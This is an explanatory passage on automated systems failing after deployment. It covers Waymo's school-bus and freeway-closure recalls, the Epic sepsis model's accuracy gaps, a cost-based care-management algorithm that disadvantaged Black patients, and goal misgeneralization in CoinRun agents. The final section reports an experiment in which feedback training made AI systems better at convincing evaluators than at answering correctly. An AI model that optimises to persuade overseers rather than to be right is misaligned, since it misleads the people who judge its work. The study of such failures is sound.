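Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service. By then the district had recorded another violation, on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. If Waymo's dates are right, the car involved already had the new software.

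The recall changed nothing on the cars, because all 3,067 vehicles it covered had received the repair by 17 November. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company filed the report on 10 December. In it, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions. The district had counted 19 passes in Austin alone, so at least seven of those either had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo linked to the defect.

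In early December the district also offered Waymo its buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses of different makes, and the session lasted four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. He doesn't say what Waymo did with the data from the session, so we can't tell from the later violations whether it helped.

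By mid-January the district's total had reached 24 violations. Five of them occurred in the last eight weeks or so, a period that included school holidays, compared with 1.5 a week before that. The fix may well have removed one cause of the violations and left others, although five events are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January violations, on 12 January 2026, had a quite different cause from the one Waymo had described in its filing. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account of it. Waymo's cars can call on *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice.

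Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. The weather was clear, the bus's red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier in the middle, so traffic both ways had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

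The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed it on the right and went by the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and none crashed.

The Waymo car did better than the four human drivers who had already passed the bus, until the person who was supposed to help its software avoid mistakes gave it the wrong answer. The defect in the recall was a calculation about holding up a priority vehicle, and the NTSB does not mention any such calculation. The November software could therefore have worked exactly as Waymo intended, and the car would still have passed the bus.

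Putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough to make automation safe, though a human fallback often makes people comfortable with it. The assistant in Michigan answered a yes-or-no question about a street more than a thousand miles away, whereas the compliance officers before Robodebt could ask an employer for more information. The NTSB has not yet explained what the assistant could see, how long they had, or why they said no. Uber had also relied on a person in Tempe, whose job was to watch a car that usually needed no help. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that mostly works.

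Wrongly waiting for the bus on East Oltorf Street would have been a much less serious error than wrongly passing it. If the bus had had no active signals, waiting would have delayed some drivers by a minute. Waymo could therefore require more evidence to move than to stay, for example agreement between two assistants. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. Their errors probably would not be independent, because both would see the same pictures, so the real gain would be smaller. Cars would also wait longer at buses that had finished loading.

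Another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route two days later. The district again asked the company to stop driving during school travel hours.

### The recall query and Waymo's reply

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had adequately fixed a defect. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the recall failed. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

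The agency's count shows that violations continued after the repair, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's position in December that its fixes were sufficient. It does not show whether the repair lowered the rate of violations. The defective software was in wide use for about two months and the repaired software for about a year, so there could be more violations after the fix even if the rate was much lower.

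Waymo's reply is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the pass and somebody to follow it up. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Both statements may be true, since violations could have continued through the winter until further changes stopped them. In that case, the fix took about four months longer than Waymo first thought.

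### Closed freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Construction crews often close freeway lanes with cones and signs, and the workers in those lanes depend on drivers to stay out.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into scheduled freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its operations to improve how its cars got information about closures and responded to them, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from an open lane into closed lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the car sped up despite the signs and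 lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. In other cases it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", so a car avoided one danger by steering into a place where people might be working. Seven months earlier, Waymo had also found that its software prioritised wrongly around school buses, but that correction did not fix the freeway problem.

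The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, according to the filing, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a *traffic break*, holding back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from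 the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesman called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

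Nobody has yet published the cause of the November incidents, so it is unclear whether the June software failed at what it was meant to do or the incidents involved situations it did not cover. The traffic break on Interstate 280 may have been one such situation. According to the recall, Waymo had improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", and that improvement would not have applied if the patrol cars were nowhere near roadworks.

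### What patches can do

Waymo fixed each of these problems by studying the incidents it knew about and changing the software or procedures that had led to them. This approach is sensible and can succeed. In an earlier case, Waymo's cars had collided with gates, chains and similar barriers across roadways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, software installed by late December 2024 significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. That is Waymo's own assessment, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. Chains across driveways look fairly similar, so a car that has learned to detect one can probably detect most others.

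A construction zone can be a closed ramp with a sign, a row of cones beside an open lane, or a police car holding traffic back. A patch for ramp closures in Phoenix did not keep cars in the Bay Area from driving between cones. In all these scenes, someone with authority has closed the road, usually to protect people on foot. A human driver who understands that can usually handle an unfamiliar arrangement of cones. The freeway incidents suggest that Waymo's software had not learned this reliably, but they can't show how close it was, because the public record includes the closures the cars drove into and no count of the ones they handled correctly.

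### Keeping the cars away

Waymo and its regulators have also kept the cars out of places where the software performs badly. The California order keeps driverless Waymos off the state's freeways, so they cannot misread cones there. This remedy requires much less of the software, and it works immediately, even if nobody knows the cause of the problem yet.

Restricting where cars drive depends on knowing where and when a problem will occur. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map, but floods are harder. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to Transport Topics. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but drove in anyway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo says that the same day it used weather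 controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent repair. But Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. The earlier restriction apparently hadn't covered all the streets that flooded, or had applied only to faster ones.

School buses fall in between. They can stop on almost any residential street, but mostly at predictable hours. The Austin district's proposal would have kept Waymo's cars off the road for a little over eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. It would have prevented nearly all the violations but taken away much of the company's business in the city. Whether that trade-off was reasonable depends on how likely a car passing a stopped bus was to injure a child, which nobody knew, and on how much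 one thinks a company may endanger other people's children while it finishes a repair. Waymo and the district disagreed, and traffic data could not have settled the matter.

A company that restricts its cars must also decide when to lift the restrictions. Waymo lifted its freeway restrictions twice in 2026, and new incursions followed each time. Suppose a car enters a closed zone once in every million freeway miles, and the company wants to show that a repair has made this rarer. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of driving $n$ million miles without an incursion would be about $e^{-n}$, which falls to 5% only when $n$ reaches 3. So the company would need about three million miles without an incursion before it could reasonably conclude that the repair had helped. Those miles would also need to include plenty of construction zones, because miles without them don't test the repair.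 Waymo has continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene if a car heads for the cones. This seems a better way to collect such miles than carrying passengers.

### A good average and repeated failures

According to Potter, Waymo claims that its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles, over the miles they have driven without a human specialist on board. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), a spokesperson claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, in the same statement that announced the school-bus recall. These are the company's own figures, and any such comparison depends on which human drivers, roads and hours it uses. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving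 on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per million miles fell. The lower crash rate supports the view that the cars are improving, but it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers.

The claims could be entirely correct and the school-bus and freeway failures just as serious as they appear. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere. A robotaxi causes 0.8 in ordinary traffic, which is 80% fewer, but in one rare situation it causes 40, ten times as many as people do. If that situation makes up one mile in 10,000, the robotaxi's overall rate is

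$$0.9999\times 0.8+0.0001\times 40\approx 0.804.$$

The robotaxi's advantage over human drivers has shrunk from 80% to 79.9%. It would have to injure someone about every 31 miles in the rare situation to lose that advantage altogether. An average over all miles is a good way to judge whether a city would have fewer injuries if robotaxis replaced its drivers, but it is almost useless to a parent who wants to know what a robotaxi does when a school bus stops.

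Injury statistics also miss the bus incidents for the simpler reason that a car passing a stop arm without hitting anyone isn't counted, however close it came. Waymo fairly points out that the defect caused no collisions and that the cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But the 19 passes in Austin are too few to show how dangerous the behaviour was. If every pass had carried a 15% chance of hitting a child, the chance of 19 passes without a collision would have been $0.85^{19}$, or about 5%, so the lack of collisions rules out only risks about that high or higher. The real risk was surely far lower, since human drivers often pass school buses and rarely hit anyone.

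Human drivers are a poor standard here. Cameras on the Austin buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 190 for each week of a 36-week school year. Waymo's cars accounted for 1.5 a week, less than 1% of the total. They were worse than the average driver only if they made up less than about 0.8% of the traffic that meets stopped buses. Without a figure for that share, the 24 violations show that Waymo's cars broke the law repeatedly, but not that they did so more often per encounter than human drivers.

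An important difference from human drivers is that the cars share software, so several can make the same mistake. When one person misjudges a row of cones, the driver behind may well get it right. On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area, and on 5 November three entered the same closure. Shared software also makes mistakes easier to fix. Illegal passes in Austin used to run at 10,000 to 12,000 a year, and Hafezizadeh attributes the decline to fewer repeat offenders. The district had to bring about that change one driver at a time, whereas Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days.

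## Hospital prediction models used on new patients and for new purposes

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the same model to warn of *sepsis*, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. But hospitals treat different patients, order different tests and keep their records differently, so a model that predicts well in one may predict badly in another. A model can also predict accurately everywhere and still do harm if its makers trained it to predict the wrong thing. A 2021 study documented a failure of the first kind and a 2019 study documented one of the second, and the two need different repairs.

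### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which combines weighted facts from a patient's record into a risk score. Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

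*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which describes how well a model ranks patients. Pick one stay with sepsis and one without, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the stay with sepsis has the higher score:

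$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(S_{\text{sepsis}}>S_{\text{no sepsis}})+\tfrac12\,P(S_{\text{sepsis}}=S_{\text{no sepsis}}).$$

The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. This means that if we pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, the model ranks the patient without sepsis higher in about 37 of 100 pairs, not that it is right about 63% of patients.

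Nurses and doctors see a model's alerts rather than its AUC. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the Michigan results work out as follows per 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, here 22 of 66, or 33%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be sepsis, here 22 of 181, or 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one case. They would learn very little from the absence of an alert, since 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

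Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to about 17 of the 22 patients the model caught per 1,000 stays. The alert might have made a difference for the other five, or 183 patients in the whole study. The hospital would have received about 38 alerts for each of these patients.

Like the water company's flag, an alert is weaker evidence where the outcome is rarer. If the model had the same sensitivity as at Michigan and again flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, then in a hospital where 2.2% of patients have sepsis, about 4% of flagged patients would have it. Staff would assess 24 patients for each case they found.

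### Why the score was worse than Epic's

Some of the gap probably came from differences between patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals, in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses. A fast heartbeat or an abnormal blood count stands out less on a ward where most patients have one. Results elsewhere also varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

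Epic had identified sepsis in its training data from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, points out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices also differ between hospitals, and even between services within one hospital. A model trained on those codes therefore partly learns how clerks and doctors filled in forms.

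The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Michigan used federal surveillance criteria, along with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Epic dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh said he considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but that its analysis wasn't wrong.

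Finally, the model took antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at two o'clock. The model would be credited with nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. The University of Michigan reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that the model did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

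Different patients and different recording habits are distribution shifts, but the other two causes are not, or not mainly. The model might well have looked poor even at the hospitals that supplied Epic's data if someone had counted only scores from before treatment there. The 2021 figures can't show how much of the gap each cause explains, so the study is weaker evidence about moving a model between hospitals than it first appears.

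### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before real use. Jercich quotes the company as recommending a higher threshold for ward doctors and nurses in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could not catch more than the third of cases the model already caught. Changing the threshold also does not affect the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk across all thresholds.

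Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have found the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. If each assessment takes a nurse five minutes, 38 assessments take a little over three hours, and many hospitals would gladly accept that to treat one patient with sepsis sooner. But that reasoning holds only if nurses take the thirty-eighth alert as seriously as the first.

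Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new model produced the alerts while the old one ran in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

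The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the developer's claim held up. The researchers also recalculated the AUC using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that the new model's scores don't just reflect what doctors already suspect.

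Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. They trained the model locally and hid its scores from staff. The results for early warning were mixed, as they report no significant loss when they kept only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they cut off the data at the first lactate order. They also cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi, in which the new version scored 0.90 and the old one 0.77 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance.

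The model still raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the 2026 thresholds so that it caught 60% of cases at every site. At Michigan, 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 20% to 26% at the other three systems. For every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model caught about 25 cases and raised 163 false alarms. Those 188 alerts are close to the 181 in the 2021 study, but the model now catches 60% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the new study defined sepsis differently and included people who only visited the emergency department.

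According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The 2021 results therefore apply to an outdated model that many hospitals had not yet replaced.

There is much less evidence on whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study suggesting that it might, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert. They warn that the hospital may have started recording milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve. Neither 2026 study measured how many deaths the model prevented.

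### Accurate predictions of cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose candidates. By industry estimates, algorithms like these score about 200 million Americans a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used model at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for a care programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

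The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, leaving race out of the inputs. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so anyone who checked them against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to average $35,541 in costs and White patients $34,059.

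Obermeyer and colleagues also had diagnoses and laboratory results. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores. If $R$ is the risk score, $C$ next year's cost and $H$ the number of active conditions, the findings were roughly

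$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid R,\text{Black}]\approx\mathbb{E}[C\mid R,\text{White}],\qquad \mathbb{E}[H\mid R,\text{Black}]>\mathbb{E}[H\mid R,\text{White}].$$

Both can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers among the likely reasons for the difference, such as not having a car, time off work or a doctor the patient trusts. They also list discrimination by doctors.

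Suppose two women each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost 12,000 dollars next year. The other can't leave her job for appointments, and her care will cost 10,200. An algorithm that predicts both costs exactly ranks the first woman higher, and if the programme takes patients with predicted costs above 11,000 dollars, only she gets a nurse. The second woman is left out because she already gets less care. Cost is a proxy for need here, as averaged income was a proxy in Robodebt, but this proxy fails even when every prediction is correct.

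### What changing the target did

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, still without race, and changed only what each one predicted. *Avoidable costs* are those from emergency visits and hospital admissions. For each algorithm, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target of prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
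|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three targets select groups that look fairly similar in cost and illness, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first target to the last. A developer who compared the algorithms only on overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice of target was unimportant.

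The study's best-known figure comes from a separate simulation. The researchers took the patients in the original algorithm's top 3% and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which wouldn't be known in advance, so it is better at measuring the size of the disparity than at predicting what a new algorithm would achieve.

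Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but their judgement had little effect on who enrolled. Of the people who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Within each band of scores, picking patients at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors saw information from patients' records, but only for patients the algorithm had already selected.

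The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its White patients. Changing the model's prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the manufacturer and the researchers planned to build the improvement into a future version. The public record does not make clear whether hospitals ever received it, so the study's figures may not describe the product today.

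### More data or a different target

If a sepsis model fails because a new hospital's patients differ from those it was trained on, training it on examples from the new hospital can fix it. The care-management algorithm did not have this problem, so another ten million patients' bills would have improved its cost estimates but left the 1,801-dollar gap. Obermeyer and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained their own cost predictor on the hospital's patients instead of national data. Only 14.1% of the patients it ranked highest were Black.

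Someone has to decide what the programme is for, because data cannot settle that. If its purpose is to save money, predicting cost is reasonable, as the researchers acknowledge. If it is to keep people out of emergency rooms, avoidable costs are a better target, and if it is to help the sickest, a measure of health is better. Data can show who gains and loses under each choice.

Counting patients' health conditions seems clearly better than counting dollars for a programme meant to help sick people, but it has flaws too. A plain count gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure. It also only partly solves the problem of unequal access to care. Patients who rarely see a doctor would still rank too low because they probably have undiagnosed illnesses.

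Developers of sepsis models also have to decide what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same encounters and found 5,832 cases under one, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A hospital that retrains the model on its own records must first choose a definition, because the records alone can't determine which patients to call septic.

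### Validation, retraining, monitoring and abstaining

Researchers usually recommend that a hospital test a model on its own patients before relying on it. Michigan's 2021 study shows what such a test can find, but Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that health systems commonly skip it. Mass General Brigham's approach seems the safest, since scores that nobody sees cannot mislead anyone. However, the value of a local test depends on the outcome it uses. A hospital that had tested the care-management algorithm against its own bills would have approved it. It needed to compare the scores with something the manufacturer had not trained on, such as blood pressure readings.

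The best evidence for local training comes from the second version of the sepsis model. At Mass General Brigham it ranked patients at least as well as it had at the vendor's own sites, whereas fixed models often perform worse at new hospitals. However, every hospital in the two 2026 studies trained the model locally, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from local data rather than a better algorithm. The case for setting thresholds locally is stronger. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

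Hospitals also have to keep monitoring a model after they install it. In April 2020, within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off the old model's sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* raises the possibility that a change in the mix of patients had made the model less accurate, but adds that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital.

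Statistical monitoring is harder once staff act on the alerts. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC weekly and saw no decline, but they did so for less than six months, with the scores hidden from staff. When staff can see an alert, they may respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics. The four-system study's definition of sepsis requires those orders, so an alert can help produce a recorded case of sepsis that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues considered this risk and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch. This is reassuring, but the older model was already producing alerts and could have had the same effect. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, whom an early warning would help most.

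A model can also *abstain*, giving no prediction when it has too little information. On Epic's advice, hospitals disregard the new version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because the early scores proved unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up from 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. That is probably too harsh, since doctors may already have been treating many of them, but the published accuracy figures exclude these patients. Hospitals still need somebody to examine people as they arrive, and staff need to know that a missing score does not mean low risk.

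Abstaining would not have helped the woman who couldn't leave work for her appointments, because the algorithm had plenty of data on patients like her and predicted her costs correctly.

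## CoinRun: an agent that kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal

The care-management algorithm predicted what its makers had trained it to predict, and changing that target improved it. A system can also go wrong when its target is right. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have not practised. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. In each one, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, gets the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The agent earns reward only for getting the coin.

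In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent was a neural network that chose each move from the current screen image alone. It practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and earned 10 points for each coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agent without training it further.

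The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Agents from other training runs did the same. The agent's skill had carried over to levels it had never seen, as the game's designers had hoped.

The share of coins an agent collects can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. The gap is too large to be chance, but the trained agent also dodged monsters and holes, so it probably survived to run into more coins. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

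Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which their agent would have touched an invisible coin. Their agent touched the real coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have influenced its path.

### Two goals with the same reward

The table shows the reward for two imaginary agents that both survive the level.

| Position of the coin | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that goes right |
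|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end (every training level) | 10 | 10 |
| Elsewhere, in the agent's path | 10 | 10 |
| Elsewhere, out of the agent's path | 10 | 0 |

Training used only levels like those in the first row. Suppose the designers had rewarded reaching the right-hand end instead of the coin. Every possible way of playing, or *policy* $\pi$, would have earned exactly the same on those levels:

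$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{coin}}(\pi)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{right}}(\pi)].$$

As with the water company's letter and postcode models, more examples of the same kind would not have helped. But a single level from the third row separates the two goals. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both on all the training distributions. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective elsewhere.

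The ambiguity allowed the agent to learn the wrong goal but doesn't explain why it did. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents often learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Moving right is useful from the first step of every level, while the coin matters only at the end.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time, which fits a goal of going right better than a goal of reaching the wall.

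Another environment was a maze with keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. An agent can therefore learn to pursue a proxy, in this case collecting keys, that doesn't perfectly match the reward even in training.

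### Wrong rewards and lost skills

*Goal misspecification* means giving a system a flawed measure of what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Such a system scores well on the measure it was trained on, and the people who wrote the measure can fix the measure. By contrast, the CoinRun agent's training reward was correct on every level and needed no fixing, but the agent scored badly on it once the coin moved.

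The failure also differs from a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its past reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but this one did worse because it had the skill to keep reaching the wrong spheres.

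### Moving the coin in a few training levels

The obvious repair is to place the coin at random in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with increasing shares of such levels. A share of just 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Larger shares helped more.

This is a better result than one might expect. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up in about 59% of levels with a moved coin, as Armstrong and colleagues found, then ignoring it costs

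$$0.02\times(1-0.59)\approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8% of the available reward. That was apparently enough for training to change what the agent pursued. The dialysis households were one case in 10,000 and would give a training algorithm far less to work with.

Small variations in training don't always help. In another of the researchers' mazes, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner remained a good way to find the cheese.

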